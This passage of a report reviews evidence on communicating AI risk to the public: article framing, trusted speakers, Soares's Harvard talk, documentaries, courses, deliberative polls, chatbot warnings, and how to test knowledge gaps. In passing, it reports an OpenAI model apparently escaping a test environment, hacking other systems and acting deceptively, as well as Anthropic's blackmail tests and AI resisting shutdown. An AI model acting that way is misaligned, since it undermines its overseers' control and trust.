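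Afterwards, people rated AI's likely effect on these areas and on quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.80. These effects are much larger than those of the single sentences tested in 2021, probably because a full article gives readers several concrete reasons to change their minds.

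The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, which could have distorted the comparison with the control group, who had no article to read. The remaining article readers were a little more patient on average, and patient people may have different views. This can't explain much of the result, since the same rule applied to both articles and they moved opinion in opposite directions.

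The article on risks had about twice the effect of the article on benefits, although it may simply have been more persuasive. It also increased the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, while the article on benefits didn't reduce that importance. But when Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment on 2,142 Americans, the positive ones made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation.

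Reading the risk article made people less likely to agree that science can overcome almost any problem and more likely to agree that it replaces old problems with new ones. The shift was small, at 0.22 points. A long campaign that presents AI as another disaster caused by science might reduce confidence in science more, but nobody has tested that.

Nobody in the experiment read both articles, though many people would in ordinary life. A parent who hears about AI tutors on Monday and AI cheating on Tuesday may end up with much the same opinion she started with. Experiments like this therefore measure the effect of one article on its own, and probably overstate its effect on readers who also hear the other side.

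### Humanlike wording

Some critics of AI coverage argue that a journalist who writes that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides" makes it seem more capable and more frightening than it is. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this at New York University with 815 people who had no background in computer science (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*).

Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about chatbots or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers prepared two versions of each text, one of which described AI in humanlike terms. For example, the humanlike version stated that nobody fully understands how large models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, people answered questions on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of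 it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether it is good for society.

The wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the texts on both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the one about whether AI would match human teachers. Small effects may still build up over years of reading, but time spent improving a leaflet is probably better used on its facts than on replacing words such as "decides".

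Another 97 people read about severe dangers in excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a news report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail tests. They came to see AI's effect on society as more negative. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if views had changed than if they hadn't. People also became less confident in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. This second result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop.

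The study reported an inconclusive result on losing control, but changing the questions may have hidden an effect. Before reading, people judged mild statements, such as that humans may come to rely too much on AI. Afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, as one would expect, but it fell by only 0.14 points among people who had read about severe dangers, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 points among those who had read neutral texts. This suggests that the dangers text raised concern about losing control. The study's test would miss this effect because it checked only whether that group's own answers had changed.

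### Definitions and individual victims

Wording can still matter when the aim is to explain what AI is. The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, describes its pilot survey of 250 people in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Each person saw one of five short definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Their scores on nine questions about AI improved, and the two best definitions made people less likely to describe AI as a conscious being.

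This is weak evidence of better understanding. One of those two definitions told people that AI has no awareness, and one of the nine questions asked whether AI can develop a consciousness, so some participants may just have repeated what they had read. The definition is also too narrow for 2026, when AI agents send emails and run programs. A parent who thinks of AI only as a way to find patterns won't see why anyone worries about losing control of it.

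Another choice is whether to describe one victim or many. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable person increased it more than stories based on statistics. Readers found the personal stories more vivid, and this accounted for the difference.

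A true story about one person can mislead readers about how common a harm is, because people judge frequency partly by how easily they can think of an example. A parent who reads about one teenager's death after long conversations with a chatbot may overestimate the danger to her own son. Trippenbach and colleagues recognise this effect but consider such stories useful for raising AI's salience, however common the harm is. That may suit a campaign group, but a teacher should give the story together with the best available figure for how often such harm happens, or tell the class if there isn't one.

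### Choosing by aim

The evidence is strongest for changing stated opinions, because most of these researchers measured those. It is much weaker for a bank that wants customers to agree on a password or a counsellor who wants a teenager to sleep. None of the researchers checked what participants did at home or how they felt the next day.

For the counsellor, the results on fear are mainly a warning. An article that makes people rate a risk as extremely high does not reassure them, and the hopeful article also left people more willing to look for information about the risks.

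| Aim | Choice the evidence favours | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate beliefs | Cover present harms and extinction, say which claims are uncertain, and give figures with any personal story | Good that mentioning extinction doesn't distract people from present harms (Hoes and Gilardi); weak on what improves understanding (FrameWorks Institute) |
| Support for a policy | Describe concrete risks in a full article and explain how the policy would reduce them; use a more fearful tone for a pause than for regulation | Fairly good that risk articles shift stated opinion (Palm and colleagues); weak on tone (Roniger) |
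| Useful action | Choose a risk close to people's lives, recommend one step and explain why it works | Good in health campaigns (Tannenbaum and colleagues); weak for AI, where Trippenbach and colleagues measured only what people said would move them |
| Less distress | Avoid fearful articles, and offer a step only if it would really help | Very weak, since no experiment here measured distress after people had finished |

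## Choosing who speaks and in what setting

If a school invites an engineer from a chatbot company to talk to parents about AI, she might know the product better than any other speaker, but many parents would doubt her. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none, while only 3 percent had a lot.

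### Whom people trust

Other questions make this distrust look less settled. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May survey of 1,048 US adults by the polling company Morning Consult. Just 12 percent agreed that the leaders of AI companies were generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people ran the companies, so at least 60 percent agreed with neither statement. Quinnipiac asked people to pick a level of trust, and many who had never thought about these leaders may have picked a low one.

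Morning Consult also asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust is the share who trusted a group minus the share who didn't.

| Whom people judged | Net trust to use AI responsibly |
| --- | --- |
| Themselves | +16 |
| Family members | +7 |
| Friends | +5 |
| Healthcare providers and hospitals | −1 |
| Schools and universities | −3 |
| AI companies | −14 |
| News organisations | −22 |
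| The federal government | −28 |

People seem to trust those close to them to tell the truth about AI, as well as to use a chatbot sensibly. The public relations firm Edelman (2025) surveyed 5,000 people in five countries in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that, on average, "someone like me" was about twice as trusted to tell the truth about AI as a chief executive or government leader. Another parent might therefore be more convincing than the engineer, despite knowing much less. The school could ask a parent to chair the evening and put the other parents' questions to a specialist.

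Researchers are among the more trusted sources of guidance on AI safety. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69 percent of 2,000 US adults named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most, while far fewer named companies. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it had an interest in this result.

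The pollster's full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), adds that one in five people trusted nobody. That share was higher both among people who had never used AI (35 percent) and among those who scored highest on a 16-question test of what AI can already do (26 percent). The lowest scorers trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, so a company speaker may be most persuasive to the people least able to check her claims.

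Researchers can come first on such a list without being widely trusted. In 2024 the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 28 percent of Americans considered AI scientists trustworthy, compared with 54 percent for climate scientists and 59 percent for scientists in general. Only 15 percent thought AI scientists shared their values. Some respondents may have been thinking of company employees, whereas the Future of Life Institute's poll specified universities and non-profits. The center traced the negative views mainly to a belief that AI science has unintended consequences. Researchers may address that concern better by talking openly about what could go wrong than by listing their qualifications.

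The preference for academics dates back to at least 2019. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that Americans trusted university researchers most to build AI (50 percent), just ahead of the US military (49 percent).

American results don't carry over to every country. Laughlin reports net trust in ChatGPT of 80 in Nigeria and 73 in India, but 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada, so a company speaker might do better in Nigeria than in the United States. Trust in official speakers varies too. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that a median of 53 percent across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

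### Experiments on speakers

Polls show whom people say they trust, but experiments can test whether the speaker changes what people believe. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether nuclear-powered submarines were feasible, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Trusted sources changed more opinions at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later. The students learned the facts equally well from both kinds of source. A trusted speaker may therefore matter less to a teacher explaining what AI can do than to a campaigner who wants signatures that evening.

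People also tend to believe a speaker who argues against his own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he called for stronger courts than when he called for weaker ones. A company head who warns about his own product might gain credibility in the same way, though listeners can also suspect him of advertising how powerful the product is, or of wanting rules that would hurt his rivals.

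Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how US focus groups reacted in July to warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. The consultancy had participants turn a dial as they listened to show their reactions. Liberals found the use of these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

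In August it replaced the three men with an account of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer struck them as fearmongering. A real event may persuade people whom no speaker could. However, the August script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and a stronger argument about dehumanisation replaced a weak one about AI making people dumber. There was no control group, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from dropping the three men.

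Experts may also have effects they don't intend. In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 24 invented social media posts criticising AI to 102 students in China. Half the posts came from accounts that appeared to belong to experts, and half the posts in each group were heated. Students rated AI as slightly more useful after criticism from experts (4.77 on a seven-point scale) than after criticism from others (4.58).

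The researchers suggest that students distrust experts and react against them. A simpler explanation is that each account had its own posts, so the experts and the others said different things. A post complaining that AI will replace half an office also implies that AI is good at office work.

The result on anxiety is more useful. Heated posts raised anxiety by about 0.7 points when they came from non-experts and by about 1.0 when they came from experts. The difference is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treated some 2,400 ratings as independent although they came from only 102 people. Still, an expert who wants to inform people without frightening them has good reason to write calmly.

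### The gateway belief model

A speaker can also report what experts as a group believe. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model to explain how this changes opinions. In the model, people who hear that most experts agree on a claim raise their estimate of how many do. They then become more likely to believe the claim and to worry about the problem, which makes them more willing to support action.

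Their evidence came from telling Americans that 97 percent of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. Participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but their own beliefs changed much less. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested such messages on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The messages again raised estimates of agreement, and slightly increased belief in climate change and worry about it, but didn't increase support for public action.

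Dan Kahan has objected that people dismiss experts who contradict their own group. Messages about scientific consensus have mostly not backfired in that way, though some people may take near-unanimous agreement as a sign that scientists punish dissent.

The model fits AI poorly because on the most disputed questions there is no 97 percent agreement to report. AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction vary enormously, so an honest speaker would have to say that experts are divided. Hearing this would leave both Ruth's brother, who thinks no serious researcher worries about extinction, and someone who thinks they all expect it better informed, but he might become more concerned and the other person less.

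Experts agree more on narrower claims, such as that chatbots state falsehoods, and a speaker can use the model for those claims. She should avoid implying that experts agree as much about forecasts.

Putting one expert from each side on a stage can also mislead an audience about how much experts agree. In a 2016 study, Derek Koehler told people how many experts took each side of various issues. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which experts nearly agreed from issues on which they were split. A school that invites a worried researcher and a relaxed one should therefore also tell parents how common each view is.

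### The expert statements of 2023

Experts signed two public warnings about AI in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Sentience Institute, a US research group, counts over 33,700 signatures and calls the signatories experts, but anyone could sign online. In May the Center for AI Safety published the one-sentence statement on extinction. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of other researchers and industry leaders.

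A list of signatures can't reveal how widely experts agree, which is

share who agree = experts who agree / all experts asked

because it gives at most a minimum for the top number and nothing for the bottom one. When O'Donovan and colleagues looked for AI researchers to survey, they found almost 100,000 authors to invite. If 1,000 of them had signed a statement, that would be 1 percent, and the other 99 percent might agree, disagree or never have seen it. The statements could still correct the belief that no serious researcher worries about extinction, since a few famous names are enough for that.

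Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 2,444 US adults afterwards, in April 2023. Fifty-one percent would support a pause on certain kinds of AI research and 25 percent would oppose one, although most worried little about AI from day to day. In July, 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In 2024, about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it.

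None of these polls can show what the statements achieved, because they didn't compare people who had heard of the statements with similar people who hadn't. The leading companies didn't pause, and respondents can agree that something "should be a global priority" without giving anything up.

### A book and an evening at Harvard

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. They argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop companies from building it. They made the book the centre of a campaign of talks and interviews.

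The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. Sales figures don't show whether buyers finished it or changed their minds, and someone who buys a book with that title may already be worried.

One of the talks, which Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026, came with a survey. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

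About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Afterwards they also said how much they had known about the topic beforehand. The table leaves out one person who said they had known nothing.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
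| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Across the whole group, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, by 20 points, but with only seven ranges it can jump a whole range when a few people in the middle change their estimates.

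Newcomers and experts clearly responded differently. If both groups had been equally likely to raise their estimates, a split as lopsided as nine of 15 newcomers and none of ten experts would be very rare. The percentages are rough, though. These results are compatible with a true share of anywhere from about a third to more than four-fifths among newcomers, and up to about 30 percent among experts. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to conclude that experts in general would.

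The audience had chosen to hear a talk about AI killing everyone. Before it began, their median estimate of that risk was already 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who think the subject is silly mostly didn't come, and the talk might have irritated them.

Forty of the people who took the survey before the talk didn't take it again afterward, and some may have left early because the talk didn't convince them. If none of the 40 had changed their minds, the share who raised their estimates would fall from 33 to 22 percent.

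There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the talk and how much from answering the same question twice. The survey was anonymous, which reduces the pressure to please the organisers but doesn't remove it.

Soares also argued for one position. A speaker who is relaxed about AI risk, such as Yann LeCun, might have shifted the same newcomers' views just as far in the other direction. Kestin's questions made the evening fairer, but the book's author still gave most of the answers. Soares also wrote the paper that evaluated his talk, with one co-author.

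Asking the familiarity question after the talk could also bias the results, though less obviously. A woman who had read a few articles might have said "a moderate amount" on arrival, but "a little" after an hour of arguments she had never heard. If people who changed their minds were more likely to lower their rating, the talk would seem to have affected newcomers more than it did.

Kestin and Soares note that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and they take this as a sign of genuine updating. But good salesmanship also makes people more confident. Newcomers' confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour, which could just as well be a warning sign, since the question divides people who have studied it for years.

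A changed estimate doesn't prove that someone has learned anything either. Suppose one man raises his estimate from 30 to 70 percent because he now understands why an AI system might resist being switched off, and another does so because Soares seemed clever and sincere. The survey would show the same change for both. To test what they had learned, Kestin could have asked them to explain the main argument, give the best objection to it and describe roughly how researchers' opinions are distributed.

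### Online video and documentary film

Video can reach people who would never go to a lecture. In July 2025 the career advice charity 80,000 Hours released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, which retells a scenario in which AI systems escape human control. It drew millions of views on YouTube. Some viewers come across a video there through YouTube's recommendations, without looking for it, but YouTube mostly recommends videos to people who have watched similar ones. View counts also include people who stopped watching before the end.

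A documentary can include more speakers than a lecture. In *The AI Doc* (2026), Daniel Roher interviews people who expect disaster, people who expect abundance and the heads of AI companies. A viewer who distrusts one of them may believe another. Viewers also see that the speakers disagree, but they don't learn how many researchers share each view.

Some evidence suggests that video changes people's minds. The Existential Risk Observatory's small surveys, which had no control group, found that videos raised people's estimates of extinction risk more than articles did. Research cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* found that video messages can change how people think a chatbot works and how much they rely on its answers. Those changes are more useful to a bank or a school than a higher estimate of extinction risk.

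Better evidence on documentaries comes from a study of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 film about climate change. The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed cinema audiences and found that after watching the film, people knew more, were more concerned and were more willing to cut their emissions. A month later, their willingness hadn't reliably led to action.

The economist Grant Jacobsen studied what people bought rather than what they said. In the two months after the film's release, purchases of carbon offsets rose by 50 percent in areas within ten miles of a showing, relative to other areas. At other times, purchase rates were similar in both groups of areas. The film probably did cause some people to act, but only briefly, and acting took just a single payment. A film about AI would need to offer an equally easy action, such as agreeing on a family password that evening.

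### Public courses

Courses take more time and can teach more. In 2018 the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor launched Elements of AI, a free online course on what AI is and how machine learning works. They wanted to teach 1 percent of Finns, or about 55,000 people. The course later became available in other languages, and more than a million people around the world signed up. About 40 percent of participants were women, a high share for a computing course.

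Sign-ups measure interest, and many people who start a free online course never finish it. The course was also designed to explain how AI works, so someone could complete it without learning much about the debate over losing control of AI.

A voluntary course can widen the knowledge gap even if everyone who takes it learns the same amount. Suppose it raises each participant's test score by 5 points, and 10 percent of graduates but only 2 percent of other people take it. The average rises by 0.5 points among graduates and by 0.1 among everyone else, so the gap grows by 0.4 points.

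The US Department of Labor tried a format that requires much less of people. The blog post *AI Literacy in 2026* (h-ludens, 2026) describes "Make America AI Ready", a course the department launched on 24 March 2026. Anyone could text "READY" to a number and receive a week of lessons lasting about ten minutes a day. The department said it had designed the course for people who were "a little fearful of or unsure about AI".

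This might reach a warehouse worker who would never enrol at a university. The blogger expects fear to go away once people get a useful reply from a chatbot, but gives no results from the course, so we don't know whether 70 minutes of lessons makes anyone less afraid. Frightened people may also avoid the course, just as some avoid chatbots. A worker who mainly fears losing his job might finish the week able to write a good prompt and still expect to be replaced.

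Who delivers the lessons may matter too. The federal government had the lowest net trust of any group in Morning Consult's survey. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* found the same doubt in most groups in June, though Republicans were divided. People might pay more attention to the same lessons from their employer, union or local library.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

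Organisers can reduce self-selection by inviting randomly chosen people. In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen people hear from specialists with different views, question them, talk in small groups and write recommendations. Belgium held one in 2024, when 60 residents chosen by lot met over three weekends and set out their views on AI in the European Union.

A deliberative poll works similarly but ends with a questionnaire instead of joint recommendations. The organisers survey a random sample, give them a balanced briefing, let them discuss it and question experts, and then survey them again. The best versions also survey similar people who took no part, a comparison the Harvard event lacked.

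In 2023 Stanford University and Meta held a deliberative poll on AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. It covered how chatbots should behave, including how humanlike they should be. Meta, which makes chatbots, helped choose that subject. A different sponsor might have asked whether companies should build more powerful systems at all.

Choosing people by lot helps only partly, because most people invited decline, and those who accept have more free time and more interest in public affairs than other people. The format also reaches very few people. The Belgian panel included about one resident in 200,000, and Ruth's neighbour would learn about such a panel only from the news, if at all. Such panels are better for finding out what ordinary people think once they have heard both sides than for informing a whole country.

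Organisers can include more people if they drop the meetings. CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* (2026) describes a project by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, that ran seven rounds of deliberation and surveyed people in 70 countries. According to the headline, the study suggests that people may be willing to believe a chatbot as a speaker.

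### Notices and conversations inside chatbots

A notice inside a chatbot reaches people while they are using it, whether or not they are interested in AI risk. Most chatbots show only a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* reports an experiment that compared that line with fuller warnings. Researchers asked 500 US adults about using chatbots for health information and showed the fuller warnings to some of them, chosen at random.

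The fuller warnings were a series of cards, each with the name of a risk, an example of a chatbot's reply and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Some people saw cards specifically about health, and some also read why chatbots make such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

People who saw the cards trusted chatbots less (2.73 on a five-point scale) than those who saw only the standard line (3.13). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, but explaining the causes made no clear difference. Because the cards were assigned at random, these results are much better evidence of cause and effect than the Harvard survey.

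Trust fell most among people who knew least about AI, which narrowed the gap in trust between them and better-informed people. This finding is less certain than the overall fall in trust. The researchers looked for ten such differences between kinds of people, and with ten tests, a result this strong would turn up by chance more than a quarter of the time. They also measured knowledge with only two questions and didn't test it again afterwards, so the study can't show whether the gap in knowledge changed.

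The cards didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Many wrote that they would check important information, but few said what they would check or how. A few drew the wrong lesson, including one participant who read an example about privacy and concluded that the chatbot could look up a real person's medical records. A card might work better if it ended with one step, such as asking a pharmacist before changing a dose.

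The experiment also held people's attention in a way that a real notice can't. Participants were paid, took 24 minutes on average and had to wait five seconds before moving on from each card. Someone who wants to know whether a rash is serious will probably close a real notice as fast as they can.

A chatbot could also explain AI risk in conversation and answer each person's own doubts. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. People can have such a conversation without traveling, and unlike a lecture to 180 people, it can start from what each person already thinks.

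If a chatbot is used to teach people about AI risk, the company that makes it decides how it talks about the company's own products. The company could make it a little too reassuring, and the users who know least would find that hardest to notice. A school that wanted to use a chatbot could ask independent researchers to write the material and check a sample of the chatbot's answers.

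## Testing whether a campaign narrowed the gap

Suppose Ruth's county library wants to send residents a six-week email course on AI risks, and the librarians hope it will help the people who know least catch up. They need to plan the test before sending the first email, because they can't measure afterwards what people knew beforehand.

### Planning the test

The librarians should start by writing down their aim. Testing a course meant to give people accurate beliefs takes different questions from testing one meant to win support for a policy, prompt useful action or reduce distress. Narrowing the gap is a separate aim, since a course can teach everyone a lot without narrowing it.

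Next, the evaluators divide people into two groups to compare, which they could do by education or by scores on a short quiz about AI. If they use a quiz, they shouldn't reuse its scores as the "before" measurement. Some people end up in the low group because they guessed badly that day, and they will tend to do better next time without having learned anything. Lucky guessers in the high group will tend to do worse, so the gap would seem to shrink even if the campaign had no effect. Dividing people with a separate quiz a few weeks earlier avoids this.

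The knowledge questions need answers that experts with different views accept. The librarians could send a draft to one researcher who fears that AI will cause human extinction and one who finds the idea far-fetched, and drop every question they answer differently. They would drop "AI will probably cause human extinction" but could keep "AI researchers largely agree on the chance of extinction", because both researchers would call it false. Some of the wrong answers should make AI sound more dangerous than it is and others less dangerous. Otherwise someone who believes every alarming claim could get a high score.

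The librarians then draw lots within each group to choose which half takes the course now. The other half form a control group and take it after the test. This makes the two halves similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. The organisers of a television campaign can't hide it from a control group, but they can draw lots to decide whom to encourage to watch.

Everyone answers the same questions before the course, just after it and some weeks later. The last survey shows whether the gap changes once the course ends, as Tichenor and colleagues suggested it can when publicity stops.

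Each survey should also measure distress and efficacy, since people could learn a lot and also become more distressed. The GAD-7, a widely used anxiety screening questionnaire, asks seven questions about the previous two weeks, so it suits a six-week course better than a one-hour talk. To measure efficacy, the librarians could ask people whether they think a family password would stop a voice fraudster, and separately whether they could get their own family to agree on one. The librarians should also decide in advance how much extra distress would make them change the course.

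### When everyone learns and the gap grows

The table gives invented results, as the share of questions people answered correctly.

| Group | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better-informed, with the course | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Less-informed, with the course | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Better-informed, no course | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Less-informed, no course | 40% | 45% | 5 points |

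Everyone who took the course learned something, but the gap between the better-informed and the less-informed grew from 20 to 30 points. People without the course also improved by 5 points, perhaps because AI was in the news. The course itself therefore added 15 points for the better-informed and 5 for the less-informed, and its effect on the gap was

(20 − 5) − (10 − 5) = 10 points

A positive result means that the course widened the gap. But suppose the news had raised the better-informed in the control group from 60 to 70 percent and left the less-informed there at 40. The result would then be (20 − 10) − (10 − 0) = 0. The gap would still have grown to 30 points among people who took the course, but the news would have caused the increase.

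An easy test can make the gap appear to narrow when it hasn't. If the better-informed had started at 95 percent, they could have gained 5 points at most, however much they learned. The librarians should include some questions that few people can answer at the start.

### How many people the test needs

Chance can change a gap between two surveys, just as it can change a poll result. If each person answers one question and the librarians compare the answers after the course, the number of people they need in each of the four groups is roughly

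n = 7.85 × (sum of p(1 − p) over the four groups) / d²

where p is the share of a group that answers correctly and d is the change in the gap that they want to detect. The number 7.85 gives them an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5 percent significance level. With the invented results, the sum is 0.885. For a change of 10 points, d is 0.10, so they need about 695 people in each group, or about 2,800 altogether.

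Testing whether the course taught people anything would take far fewer people, about 700, even though its average effect was also 10 points, midway between 15 and 5. A change in the gap is harder to detect because it is the difference between two effects, each estimated from only half the people. An evaluation can therefore be large enough to show that a campaign works but much too small to show whether it widened the gap.

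A longer test reduces the number of people needed, because luck affects scores less. Suppose people answer 20 questions and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The librarians would then need about 126 people in each group, or about 500 altogether. If scores before and after the course had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores would cut the total to about 260.

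These numbers assume that everyone reads the course, which is unlikely. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much this matters. They randomly divided 3,160 users of their chatbot into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

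The subject never came up in 40 percent of cases, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and later added prompts about economics. Opinions in this group moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single conversation devoted to the subject moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the librarians tested their course by paying people to read it, they could overestimate its effect in the same way.

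If 60 percent of the people in each group open the emails, a 10-point change in the gap among them becomes a 6-point change among everyone assigned to the course, and the librarians need about 1,400 people instead of 500. A fair comparison includes everyone in the draw, even those who never opened an email, because the people who did are probably keener than average and nobody knows who in the control group would have opened the emails.

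### What happened with Sesame Street

The best-known argument about whether an educational campaign widened a gap concerns *Sesame Street*, an American television programme for young children that began in 1969. Its makers particularly wanted to help disadvantaged children prepare for school. According to *Measuring and debating effectiveness*, a history of the dispute, the Educational Testing Service tested 943 children in the first year, 731 of them disadvantaged. Children who watched the most learned the most, and disadvantaged children who watched often learned more than advantaged children who watched less. The makers publicised this second result as a sign that television could reduce the gap.

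That comparison sets keen viewers from one group against less keen viewers from the other, so it mainly shows that children who watched more also learned more, not that the gap narrowed. The gap would narrow only if disadvantaged children gained more than advantaged children when both watched as much as they normally would.

Cook, Appleton and colleagues (1975) reanalysed the data in *Sesame Street Revisited*. The original researchers had encouraged some families to watch, which rarely happens in ordinary life. Without that encouragement, children gained in only a few skills, such as recognising letters and numbers, and these gains were very small or could have been due to chance. Audience figures also suggested that better-off children watched more. Cook concluded that the programme was "probably increasing achievement gaps in those domains where it effectively teaches".

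The audience figures are the weakest part of this argument. The programme's makers commissioned surveys in poor neighbourhoods in the 1970s, which found that it reached over 90 percent of its audience there and that two-thirds to three-quarters watched regularly. A gap in viewing may have existed at first and then shrunk.

The original evaluators replied that closing the gap had never been a goal, although many of the makers' documents said it was. In 1998 Joan Cooney, who had led the project, said that the gap had remained because poor and middle-class children had both improved. The makers might have avoided much of this argument if they had committed to one aim before the first broadcast.

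Later evidence is more favourable. The economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine compared children from places with good and poor television reception. In the World Economic Forum's *Can children's television improve school outcomes?* (2015), they write that the programme made children readier for school. Wellesley College's *New Study Finds Sesame Street Improves School Readiness* reports that the effects were largest in economically disadvantaged areas. This result and Cook's could both be right, because Kearney and Levine measured whether children later kept up with the school year for their age. Better-off children rarely fall behind, so they had less room to improve.

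Cook argued more broadly that a programme open to everyone is unlikely to close a gap unless the people who are behind use it more or get more help with it. The librarians could give the less-informed group extra help, such as a weekly phone call from a volunteer. They could test this too by drawing lots to decide who gets the calls.

### What reviews of other subjects found

Hwang and Jeong (2009), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Gap Hypothesis*, combined 71 results from 46 studies and found an average correlation of 0.28 between education and knowledge. If the population were split into a more educated half and a less educated half, that correlation would mean a knowledge gap of about 0.6 standard deviations, or 12 points on the librarians' 20-question test.

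The gap didn't grow over time and was no larger for heavily publicised issues. This is evidence against the hypothesis that more news widens the gap, but not evidence that there is no gap. Gaps were smaller for health and science than for social and political topics, and smaller for local or personal issues than for international ones. A course on voice fraud may therefore leave a smaller gap than one on AI treaties.

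The size of the gap also depended on the type of question. According to *Knowledge Gap Research* (2010), a blog post about the review, gaps were smaller when researchers counted how many arguments people could list, regardless of quality, than when they asked for facts. If the librarians asked factual questions before the campaign and asked people to list risks afterward, the gap might shrink for that reason alone.

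A newer review, *What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019), examined research published between 1966 and 2018 and found instead that more information in the media widened gaps. Print and especially online media seemed to widen them, while television kept them about the same. The findings may differ partly because the newer review covers another decade of online news.

Lind and Boomgaarden also found that educated people knew more than less educated people only about topics that weren't politically contested. If AI becomes a party issue, the librarians may need to compare people by politics as well as education.

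### How long the effects last

Most of the evidence on how long messages last concerns political opinions, not knowledge, and none of the experiments in this part tested a campaign about AI risk. Researchers usually calculate

persistence = effect at the later survey / effect just after the message

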